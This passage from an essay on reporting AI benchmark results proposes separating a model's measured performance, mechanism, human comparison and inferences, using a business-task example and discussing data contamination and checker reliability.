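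A dismissive claim might be "GPT-6 Astra only predicts words, so it can't do office work". A better version would be:

GPT-6 Astra attempted 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each and succeeded in 58% of its attempts. Its estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row averaged 47%. It worked by producing text one token at a time, including commands that software carried out. Comparing it with office workers would require them to do the same tasks with the same software. It can probably do many tasks of this kind reliably, but a company should find out which ones before depending on it. If it often failed tasks that it had completed 20 times in a row, that would show that its reliability had been overestimated.

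Both versions are too long for a headline, but an editor could leave out the inference and keep the numbers, as in "OpenAI model solves 234 of 4,000 open maths problems".

Good evidence supports some parts of this practice. The business tasks show that the number of attempts can completely change a result, and the lower scores on new school maths problems show why it matters whether a model has seen the questions. Simple arithmetic shows why a report should state how reliable the checker is.

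The case for testing people under the same conditions rests more on argument than on evidence. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark papers don't compare models with people, but that doesn't show that the papers that do so reach better conclusions. The case for separating a model's performance from what is inferred from it is also mainly logical, though evidence that models fail in unexpected places makes the separation more important.

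Nobody seems to have tested whether the four statements help readers. Researchers could give some people a headline and others the four statements about the same result, ask both groups which new tasks the model would manage, and then have the model try them.
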